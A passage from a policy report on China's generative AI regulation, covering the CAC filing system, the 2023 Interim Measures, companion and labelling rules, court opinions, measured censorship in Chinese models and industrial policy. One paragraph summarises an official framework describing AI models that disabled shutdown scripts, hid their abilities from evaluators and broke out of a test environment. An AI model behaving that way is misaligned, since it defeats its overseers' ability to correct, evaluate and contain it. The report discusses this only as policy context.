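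This saves officials from repeating tests on the same model. It also makes a filed model more valuable, because other companies can build on it with less paperwork. TC260-003 went further by requiring any service based on another company's foundation model to use one that had been filed. The national standard's chapter on model safety omits that requirement.

The route is less useful to a company that wants to build on a foreign model. Yin and colleagues report that the CAC reviews products that rely on foreign services or overseas infrastructure more cautiously, partly because such services often lack the content controls that China requires. Foreign companies can still complete the filing. Apple has done so for Apple Intelligence, and it extended the filing to tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

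### The official totals

The CAC now announces totals about every two months. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the figures for 2023, 2024 and July 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers the end of 2025, and the difference between its figures gives 105 registrations a year earlier. The totals for February and June 2026 are in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The October figures are from the CAC's notice.

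| Date | Generative AI filings | Registrations of apps |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | — |
| August 2024 | 188 | — |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| July 2025 | More than 490 | — |
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations grew faster, from 46 in January and February to 224 in September and October.

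The CAC publishes only the filings that succeed, so these totals don't show how often it turns companies down. The 1,245 successes could have come from 1,300 applicants or from 5,000. A lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again. Companies that are still trying, or that have given up, don't appear in the figures.

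The share of Chinese models that have completed the filing does not show how often applications succeed. In May 2024, the Chinese technology publication 36kr counted 305 models and estimated that about 45 percent had completed the filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had applied, the share among the remaining models would be about 56 percent. Some companies without a completed filing were probably still waiting, and others may not have applied.

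In February 2026, Beijing city officials said that one-on-one guidance for companies had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city's filing times matter nationally because it accounts for 30 percent of all filed models, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). If the average covers only companies that have finished filing, it leaves out those still adjusting their models and so understates the wait a new applicant should expect.

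### Registration or license?

In early 2024, two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy disagreed about whether this system worked like licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI companies were "merely required to register their security assessment filings with local offices" of the CAC, and no longer needed a license before launching. Sheehan wrote that regulators were treating the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process" by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

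The disagreement affects what the Chinese government could do about more dangerous AI. If companies only register, officials would need new powers to keep a hazardous model from the public. If the filing works as a license, officials could add tests for other dangers to a procedure companies already follow.

For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. Bit Wise concluded that regulators get access to these products before launch and can stop them from going online. Companies therefore need official permission to launch them, whatever the process is called. Chinese law is stricter on this point than the FRONTIER Act would be, since the American bill would not normally require official approval before a release.

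Zhang may still have been right about some companies. Zhang relied on interviews from December 2023, when the procedure was only a few months old. Bit Wise found that the procedure was still changing in 2024, and that one company's experience could differ from another's three months earlier. Zhang's description also fits the lighter registration quite well, because local offices handle it and it covers apps that use an already tested model. The lawyers Zhang interviewed could have been thinking of such apps.

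Part of the dispute also comes from confusing whether a company needs permission with whether permission is hard to get. The growing totals and Beijing's shorter waits suggest that approval has become easier to get, which is the part of Zhang's argument that has held up best, but they don't show that a chatbot company can operate without approval.

A licensing requirement also means little if companies can safely ignore it. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content. That wording suggests a small unfiled service might go unnoticed for some time. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the number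 of services and apps that had completed either procedure by the end of October, but the campaign also covered other violations, so the figure doesn't show how many companies had skipped the filing.

The system has become more formal since Bit Wise's interviews. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering limiting full review to higher-risk models. That August the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce its cost to companies. The CAC has not announced a general system of risk levels, but the growth of local registration has had a similar effect by keeping hundreds of apps out of the full procedure. The national standard now lists both filing and registration among the work it supports.

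The CAC has added checks for products that worry it more. AI companions that imitate people must undergo a security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, and app stores must verify that they comply before listing them. The September and October filings included the first companion service that the CAC has counted separately in its notices, and three AI services that run on the phone itself. Under the national standard, a company that offers an on-phone service must build a safety module into the device, because the model can answer questions while the phone is offline. The module checks answers against a list of keywords and updates the list when the phone reconnects.

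## What China's rules demand and what they leave alone

The company behind Lantern could have trained its chatbot, tested it and given it to its own engineers without completing the generative AI filing. It had to file because it wanted to offer Lantern to the public. The Interim Measures of July 2023 limit the requirement to public services, and they are milder in most respects than the draft officials published three months earlier.

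### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC released the draft on April 11, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) gives it in English and Chinese, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has the final text in translation. These are the main differences:

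| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Possibly research and development as well as public services | Public services only |
| Political content | Must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Must uphold them |
| Accuracy of answers | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its accuracy and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve both |
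| Security assessment | Before any public service | For public-opinion services |
| Unacceptable answers | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct promptly and report to the authorities |
| Users' real identity | Required | Clause dropped |
| Overuse and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Fine where no other law applies | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The clause on political content changed least between the draft and the final rules. The final list of forbidden content drops the draft's catch-all for anything that might disrupt economic or social order, but adds content "harming the nation's image". In both versions, the provider is responsible as the producer of whatever its model generates.

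No company could have fully obeyed the draft's clause on accuracy, because language models sometimes invent facts and developers don't know how to stop this completely. A company can obey the final clause by showing that it has made a serious effort.

The change to the security assessment made less difference than the wording suggests. A tool that drafts engineering reports might no longer need one, but the change did little for chatbots, because the generative AI filing soon brought back prior approval in practice.

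Removing the fine also made little difference. The maximum was about $14,000, a trivial amount for Baidu or Alibaba, and regulators can still suspend a service or impose penalties under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

The change to Article 2 matters most to the race argument. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covered "research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions", which would have brought laboratory work under the rules. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering only people who develop or use such products to serve the public. The final text removes this ambiguity by exempting companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

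### What a developer can do before it files

Suppose a Chinese developer finishes a model on March 1 and the filing takes two months, the average that Beijing officials gave in February 2026. The public can't use the model until May 1, but the company's engineers can use it from March 1 to write code, produce training data and try out ideas for its successor. If the successor takes six months to build, it will be ready on September 1 with or without the filing. The company loses two months of revenue and user feedback, which could hurt a small firm badly, but its research continues.

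China's heaviest AI rules apply to services offered to the public, so its success is poor evidence about what would happen if the United States restricted training. This weakens a common reply to the race argument, that China regulates AI heavily and competes anyway. China's success is better evidence about rules for products, which make up a large part of the American debate. Even the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report on a new model only when deploying it.

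The exemption is narrower than it looks. Article 7 requires providers to train their models on data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property and personal information. A company that hopes to launch a model later must therefore choose its data carefully from the start, because it can't easily remove bad data from a finished model. Selling access through a programming interface also counts as providing a service.

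On April 2, 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued separate measures on ethics review that cover AI research itself. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the safety organization Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, explains that universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The final version dropped the draft's qualification that committees were required only "where conditions permit".

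These reviews could slow frontier research or become a formality. A company can have its own committee do the first review or hire an outside center. Two state-linked institutes are still planning the standards for assessing risks and training reviewers. Until those standards exist, it is hard to know whether a committee would stop a large training run.

The status of open-weight models is less certain because the Measures never mention them. Several Chinese legal experts wrote in *Science* in 2025 that China's rules exempt scientific research and open-source models. AI Safety in China reports that their co-authors included employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which release open-weight models and benefit from that reading. The *Science* article also acknowledged that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and recommended more caution with frontier models.

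### Labels, companions and lawsuits

Most of the later rules also concern what reaches the public. The Interim Measures already required providers to label generated images and video. Since September 1, 2025, more detailed rules have required visible notices on AI-generated content that could mislead people, as well as hidden labels in the file's data. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users when they find them. These rules are binding, and the CAC enforces them with other agencies. Frontier developers must do some engineering work to comply, but the rules don't restrict what their models can do.

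The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law has more prestige but less effect. China revised the law in October 2025, effective January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and gives developers no new duties. A regulator therefore couldn't punish a company for breaking it.

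The rules on AI companions do give companies new duties. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. They need a parent's consent before providing companion services to children under 14, and they must offer separate modes for different age groups.

As in 2023, the final version was easier on companies than the draft. The December 2025 draft covered all "human-like" AI, while the final rules cover only services that provide continuous emotional interaction, and they exclude tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal, and a company with millions of users would have struggled to keep enough trained staff available for this. The final rules instead require the company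 to intervene, provide help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies were not simply giving way to industry, since they also strengthened the protection of children.

Chinese courts also regulate AI through lawsuits. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. The court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) explains that China has no dedicated AI law, so the opinion shows judges how to apply existing laws, such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. The opinion doesn't create a new licensing system or regulator.

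The opinion bars people from making or distributing recognizable copies of someone's face or voice without consent. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) adds that an AI provider can be liable if it fails to act in time after being told that its system has produced infringing content. Users can also be liable if they deliberately prompt a system to produce content that harms someone. The Beijing Internet Court had already ruled in April 2024, in the country's first case on AI voice cloning, that copying an identifiable voice without consent can infringe a person's rights.

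In China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", the court found the provider not liable, but another court held a provider responsible in a case about an invented criminal accusation. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) describes both cases and reports that the opinion's drafters saw a close resemblance between harm by generative AI and older kinds of online infringement. The drafters left open two questions with a lot of money at stake: whether anyone can hold copyright in AI output, and when developers may train on copyrighted work without permission.

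### How much Chinese models censor

The CAC has enforced the political clause of the 2023 Measures by making companies change their models. During a campaign against AI abuses from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources. It also reported that 360 and another company had improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

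Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), tried to measure the result. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked four Chinese and five American models each question, in 100 separate conversations for nearly every model. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o were from 2025.

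When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives the Chinese range as 30 to 60 percent, which leaves out ChatGLM.

The censorship included inaccurate answers as well as refusals. Pan and Xu classed about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers as completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A user who didn't know about Liu would have had no warning that anything was missing.

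Such answers could come from Chinese training data instead of deliberate filtering, since censors have been removing material from the Chinese internet for decades. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. All the models refused less often, but the drop was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 questions about less sensitive subjects, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain the gap either.

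The training data probably has some effect, which may extend to American models. Fortune (2026) describes research, published in *Nature*, on Chinese media in a widely used training dataset. The research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated any American company's model.

Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the Measures caused the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the later Chinese models. That fits a regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM also came from an academic project, and one model isn't enough evidence to separate the two influences. The study also provides little evidence about Chinese models released since early 2025.

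Articles 2 and 17 of the Measures cover only services for the public, and only some of those services need the assessment. Pan and Xu therefore overstate the law when they write that the Measures require government approval of every Chinese model before release. The same model can be subject to strict political control when it is offered as a chatbot but very little when it is used as a research tool.

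### Where the rules are thin

**Dangerous capabilities.** None of the 31 types of risk in the required self-assessment covers whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Officials could still test for these abilities themselves, though Bit Wise's sources expected the official tests to focus on politics.

TC260's 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies show the same priorities. They sort incidents into four levels of severity. Examples include large-scale misinformation that threatens national security at the highest level and a mass leak of sensitive personal data at the second-highest. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines refer only briefly to AI-enabled cyberattacks and never mention AI escaping human control. But they set up channels for reporting serious incidents to regulators, and officials could later use those channels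 for other dangers.

Chinese officials have clearly thought about the danger of losing control of AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September under the CAC's guidance, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development may outrun human control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of a test environment to attack real systems. It also calls for work on common international principles for catastrophic risks.

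The framework also lists foreign export controls as a threat to the supply of chips and software, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

Companies don't have to follow the framework and can't be fined for ignoring it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising AI products (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). A company that needs the CAC's approval for a new chatbot therefore has a reason to take it into account.

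Official concern kept growing that autumn. On November 16 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But the article did not call for slowing down (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). A likely explanation, from CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), is that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable.

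**Internal use.** The Measures apply only to public services, so they don't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, even if it is the company's strongest. This gap matters more as AI does more of the work of building AI. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. An ethics committee might have to review such a project, but the company wouldn't have to show the model to the CAC until it wanted to launch it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, would cover internal use.

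**State surveillance.** The Measures don't cover an AI system that police build to follow people across a city's cameras, because it isn't offered to the public. China's data protection law applies to state bodies, but it lets them process personal information to carry out their legal duties. In April 2026, legal scholars at Nanjing University proposed a basic AI law with a section restricting the state's own use of AI. It would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance but still allow surveillance that another law permits. The proposal has no official status, and two articles in state media that month argued against passing a general AI law.

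### More regulation, or mostly control of speech?

China has more binding national AI rules than the United States, and they do more than control speech. A ban on virtual partners for children and limits on cloning a stranger's voice have little to do with protecting the Communist Party. The Supreme People's Court has also told judges that businesses may be liable if they use algorithms to charge customers different prices without a good reason. Some people see China's system as speech control that leaves frontier development free, which underrates these other rules. American states are pursuing several of the same aims.

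On frontier development, though, that reading is mostly right. China's published rules contain nothing close to the catastrophic-risk plans that California's SB 53 requires, and its incident guidelines focus on other harms. A developer in San Francisco may therefore have more binding duties about catastrophic risk than one in Hangzhou, though the Hangzhou developer has far more duties about what its chatbot says.

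David Sacks's test, under which Americans would reject rules that China doesn't match, would produce odd results. It would allow Congress to require chatbots to pass an official review of their political answers, which the First Amendment would probably forbid, but it would not allow California to require a developer to publish a safety plan. The United States would be choosing rules based on what worries the Chinese government, which is a poor guide to what could harm Americans.

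Supporters of the race argument can still say that if Chinese developers can train frontier models and use them internally with few legal limits, an American law that delayed the same work would burden only American developers.

The published rules probably understate the Chinese government's power over developers. The CAC ran the generative AI filing process before any rule described it, so officials might intervene in a dangerous project without waiting for a new law. They could add questions about hacking and biological weapons to the tests for public chatbots, but a developer would not have to put its strongest model through those tests if it kept that model internal.

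## How China ties its rules to industrial policy

China's government can keep a chatbot offline, but it also wants the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, set that goal in a 2017 plan, several years before China's first binding AI rules. Since 2017, the government has subsidized AI companies' growth while restricting what they may offer, and the balance between the two has shifted several times.

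### Four periods of AI policy

Singer and Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, argue that the balance depends on how strong China's leaders feel. When they think China is behind in technology, they loosen control and push for growth. When they feel confident, they tighten control again. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How China's position looked to its leaders | What the government did |
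|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind in technology, with a fast-growing economy | Funded AI companies and wrote few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in fields such as facial recognition | Punished large technology companies and wrote the first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softened the generative AI rules and delayed a general AI law |
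| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's R1, but still with a weak economy | Promoted adoption and tightened some controls |

The third period supports the argument best. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In between, the CAC published its strict draft rules on generative AI. Chinese scholars held roundtables to propose changes, and Baidu, which had just released an early version of its chatbot, quietly lobbied for similar changes. When the milder final rules came out in July, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, signed second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan take the order of signatures as a sign of influence.

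The second period fits this explanation less well. Regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in November 2020, near the end of a year in which the economy grew only 2.3 percent. The boom that supposedly allowed a crackdown came later, in 2021. Hundreds of millions of people were also getting news and entertainment through algorithms by then, which gave officials a reason to regulate them that had little to do with confidence.

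In 2026 the argument gives no clear prediction, because Chinese AI companies are strong and the economy is weak. Officials tightened the rules on AI companions and research ethics, while Beijing's city government reported faster filings. This mix fits a government with conflicting motives, but almost any other set of actions would fit too. The year's record suggests that control doesn't rise or fall across all AI products at once, since officials can become stricter about virtual girlfriends for teenagers while making ordinary chatbots easier to launch.

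### Plans, funds and tight budgets

AI Plus is the government's main program for spreading AI through the economy. In mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", meaning a rallying cry that helps officials and companies raise money for AI projects. Liaoning, a province with a lot of heavy industry, promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. In August 2025 the State Council added national targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It is unclear what counts as adoption, and if owning a phone with an AI assistant is enough, China could reach 90 percent without changing how any factory or hospital works.

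China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 promises "extraordinary measures" for key technologies such as chips and selects ten new industries for special support, according to the RAND study *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026). The plan also aims to stop provinces from outbidding one another for the same factories.

The study, which covers all industries, finds that China probably spends more on industrial policy, as a share of its economy, than any other major country. One estimate puts China's spending at no less than 1.7 percent of GDP in 2019, when the comparable American figure was 0.39 percent. A higher estimate, about 4 percent of GDP in 2023, counts cheap land and credit more broadly.

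But budgets are tight, especially in the provinces and cities. Local governments used to raise a lot of money by selling land to property developers, and that income collapsed with the property market. Companies on China's stock exchanges reported about 240 billion yuan in direct subsidies in 2022 and 182 billion in 2025, while their tax breaks fell from about 367 billion yuan to 308 billion. Government purchasing fell from 4.1 percent of GDP in 2016 to 2.5 percent in 2024. None of these figures covers AI separately, so support for AI developers may have held up better than the totals.

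The national government has responded by steering other organizations' purchases toward Chinese products. In September 2025 it gave Chinese products a 20 percent price advantage in government tenders. If officials take 20 percent off a Chinese bid before comparing it, a Chinese server can cost almost 25 percent more than a foreign one and still win. State-owned companies have to consider newly developed Chinese equipment on equal terms with established products. These companies bought about 38 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, compared with the government's 3.5 trillion. A state-owned company that buys a worse machine bears much of the cost, which doesn't appear as a subsidy in the government's budget.

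Guidance funds are investment funds that governments start with public money and that often take private money too. China had fewer than 100 in 2014 and more than 2,100 in 2024. DiPippo and colleagues put the funds' total commitments at over 13 trillion yuan, about half of which has been invested. In the ChinaTalk article *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang puts committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan, based on the funds' registered capital.

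Nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Wang. In January 2025 the government added a 60-billion-yuan fund for young AI companies. Less than a year later it launched a 100-billion-yuan venture fund that is supposed to draw a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors into AI and other priority industries.

The funds have been wasteful. A study cited by DiPippo and colleagues found that, of 1,849 funds, only 26 percent had reached their target size by 2021 and only about a third had made any investments. Local funds usually have to invest at home, so a city without a promising technology company may back an unpromising one. A typical fund lasts six or seven years, but many companies working on difficult technologies need 12 to 15. In 2022 investigators accused senior managers of the national chip fund of embezzlement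 and of steering billions to favored firms. Even so, the fund's first phase had reported a return of 125 percent on its investments in listed companies.

In *Full Stack*, RAND's separate study of AI, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) expect state support to speed up Chinese progress, particularly through research, talent, subsidized computing and applications. But they credit private companies with most of the industry's growth, and they criticize how inefficiently AI chips are shared out among companies. Wasting chips is worse than making a bad investment, because American export controls make good chips hard to replace. Wang reports that developers proposed more than 500 data centers in 2023 and 2024, and that many centers have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

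Some cities subsidize companies that rent computing instead of those that build data centers. Chongqing's economic commission refunds software companies that build AI agents 20 percent of their computing bills, up to 1 million yuan a year. This might waste less, since companies still pay 80 percent of the bill and so have a reason to rent only what they need.

Wang thinks the waste also serves a purpose. After ChatGPT's release, Chinese companies built similar language models, and the country had at least 130 by mid-2023. The price war that followed cut the cost of using their models by more than 90 percent, and use of models on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times the total for all of 2024. Investors lost money, but businesses got the cheap AI that AI Plus depends on. Subsidized competition probably explains only part of the fall in prices, because OpenAI's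 estimate of how fast AI costs fall each year implies a drop of about 90 percent even without Chinese industrial policy.

### The state as investor, regulator and buyer

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) examined company constitutions, purchasing contracts and policy documents to learn what the Chinese state gets from private AI companies in return for its support. They conclude that the state relies less on commands than many foreigners assume, and that money does more than coercion to align companies with national goals.

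The Chinese state holds little or no stock in most of the country's leading AI companies. Cheng and Lim looked at 15 companies that the science ministry had named national champions in AI between 2017 and 2019, and found that state investors held an average of 6.17 percent. Ten of the 15 had no state shareholder. The average falls to 3.6 percent without Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker in which the state held 41.6 percent.

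Small stakes can give the state influence over a company. A subsidiary of the state-owned carrier China Mobile bought shares in iFlytek, a speech recognition company, and got a seat on its board and another on a committee that advises on strategy and research. Officials also use *golden shares*, stakes of about 1 percent that carry special rights, such as a veto over major decisions. The CAC controls a fund that has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. The agency that decides whether Alibaba may launch a chatbot can therefore also influence decisions in part of the company.

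Local governments do much of the daily work of steering companies. They offer subsidies, tax relief, land and investment to companies that pursue national goals, and sometimes relax enforcement in new fields so companies can experiment. Companies also help shape the rules through formal consultation and private negotiation.

Cheng and Lim found that when Chinese AI companies work for the government, contracts and regulations tightly limit what they can do with the data they get, and that companies often use public, synthetic or their own data instead. Government contracts therefore give these companies less data for improving their products than is commonly believed.

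The study gives better evidence of how the state can influence companies than of how much it actually influences them. Documents record the payments on offer but not what a company would have done without them. A company may follow official priorities because it wants the subsidy or because it fears being treated as Alibaba was. The list of champions is also old and omits DeepSeek and Moonshot. Younger developers like these may have quite different relations with the state.

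### Cities that pay companies to file

City governments link control and promotion most directly, by paying companies that complete regulatory filings. Chongqing pays 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) to a company that completes its first generative AI filing with the CAC, under a policy that runs through the end of 2027. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, offers up to 1 million yuan for the same filing and up to 200,000 yuan for a first algorithm filing, according to the trade site Laoyaoba. A company with a completed filing can also get help there with rent for a new subsidiary.

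In 2024 Beijing's municipal economy bureau introduced "model vouchers", which subsidize companies, schools and hospitals that use another company's AI model, provided the model has completed the CAC's filing. A hospital that spent 3 million yuan on access to one model could get back up to 1 million, made up of half the first million and a quarter of the other two. A developer without a filing would have to charge the hospital a third less to match the subsidized price.

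Not every city attaches this condition. Beijing's economic development zone budgets 100 million yuan a year for its own vouchers, and its published eligibility rules don't mention filing. Shanghai's call for applications doesn't mention it either. The city subsidizes computing, model use and training data in four rounds a year under 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026).

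Local officials treat a completed filing as an industrial success. Guangzhou's industry bureau publishes a guide to filing, although the CAC runs the process. In a January 2026 announcement, the Beijing Municipal Government reported that local companies had filed more than 200 models and that these models had 1.4 billion registered users.

Officials would have less reason to offer these payments if filing cost companies nothing. The payments matter to the American debate because they show that a government can impose a rule without making companies bear its full cost. A state worried about the burden of safety testing on small developers could pay for some of the tests. But the race argument is mainly about time, and money would not give developers back the time that testing takes.

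### Who gains inside China

The rules probably favor large companies over small ones, though this is an inference from how the rules work. A company that files a model prepares much the same keyword lists, test questions and reports whether it has 20 employees or 100,000. If that work costs 1 million yuan, it takes 10 percent of yearly revenue at a company that earns 10 million, but only 0.001 percent at one that earns 100 billion. A payment like Chongqing's would halve the cost in this example. The 1 million figure is invented, because there is no good public estimate of what filing costs a small Chinese company.

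A small company can avoid most of this work by registering an app that uses another company's filed model. This brings customers to Alibaba, Baidu and other companies with filed models, and vouchers like Beijing's bring more. But the number of registrations doesn't show how many small companies would otherwise have trained their own models, because training is expensive and most app developers in any country rent a model. The owners of filed models also don't seem able to charge what they like, since app developers have many models to choose from and the price war drove most margins down.

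The rules may also encourage developers to sell to businesses. The 2023 Measures cover services for the public, so a company that sells a tool to factories for internal use can often skip the filing. Beijing's vouchers weaken that advantage, because a factory gets the subsidy only if the model has a filing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency and adoption to several causes, including government priorities and shortages of computing power and capital. Nobody has separated the effect of the filing rules from that of these other causes.

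The large developers that helped draft the national standard for testing generative AI had an interest in tests that their own models could pass, but the list of drafters doesn't show what each company asked for. Large developers' influence can also help smaller ones, which stood to gain when Baidu lobbied for milder rules in 2023.

### Apple's Chinese partner

China's AI rules most clearly hurt foreign AI companies. In July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps in China that offered services related to ChatGPT. 解 and colleagues quote the store's operator as saying that the apps lacked the permits needed to operate in the country.

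Apple's experience suggests that a foreign company has to work with Chinese partners instead. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones and other devices that can pass some questions to ChatGPT, became available in the United States in October 2024, but not in China. The CAC did not approve Apple's service until July 2026. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that month that Apple would work with Baidu and Alibaba. By mid-October, Alibaba's models had been cleared for use in the service, but Apple still had not released it in mainland China (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*).

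On October 31 Apple announced that developers could test the features from November 4 and that other users would get them in December, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). Siri, Apple's voice assistant, will be able to send questions, documents and photos to Alibaba's Qwen model if the user agrees. Alibaba says it won't train its models on these requests. But the integration puts Qwen on the phones of customers who might otherwise never have tried it, and they can sign in with a Qwen account. The December release won't include the newest version of Siri.

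Apple's Chinese customers therefore waited about two years longer than its American ones. It is unclear how much of that time went on official testing, finding and negotiating with partners, or politics. American companies' own decisions matter too. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so Apple could not have used the same partner there.

China's AI rules help domestic industry partly by keeping foreign competitors out. An American law that required every frontier developer to publish a safety plan would apply equally to American and foreign companies selling in the country, so it would give domestic companies no comparable protection. This difference is a reason to be cautious about citing China's example, in reply to the race argument, as evidence that AI rules help domestic industry.

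### Is leniency an industrial policy?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that China's AI laws offer the public little protection and mainly signal to investors, courts and local officials that the government wants the industry to grow. On this view, lenient enforcement is itself an industrial policy. It may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but also increase the risk of accidents.

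This would explain why the CAC dropped the fine from its 2023 rules and lets companies retry tests their models fail. It also fits Cheng and Lim's account of local governments that combine subsidies with relaxed enforcement.

Proving the argument, though, would require showing that officials were lenient because they wanted to help the industry, and they may have had other reasons. The CAC had difficulty keeping up with applications in 2024, which may have made it more lenient. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may also have relaxed after concluding that chatbots threatened them less than they had feared. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so an unacceptable answer about Taiwan does less political harm than a post that millions of people share.

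Zhang's description also fits the rules on accuracy and dangerous capabilities much better than the controls on political speech. It is hard to argue that the 2026 ban on virtual partners for minors protects nobody, although Zhang wrote before the ban.

If Zhang is right, David Sacks has a stronger case when he complains about rules that China doesn't match, because Chinese developers would face lighter rules in practice than on paper. It is less clear how to respond, since Zhang expects the advantage to be temporary and the accidents to do serious damage, and a country that copied the leniency would take on the same risk.

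### What the crackdown cost

Chinese leniency can also end suddenly. Between 2020 and 2022, regulators stopped Ant's share sale, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it sold shares in New York. Didi's apps disappeared from Chinese app stores, and the company later left the New York exchange. The government also destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

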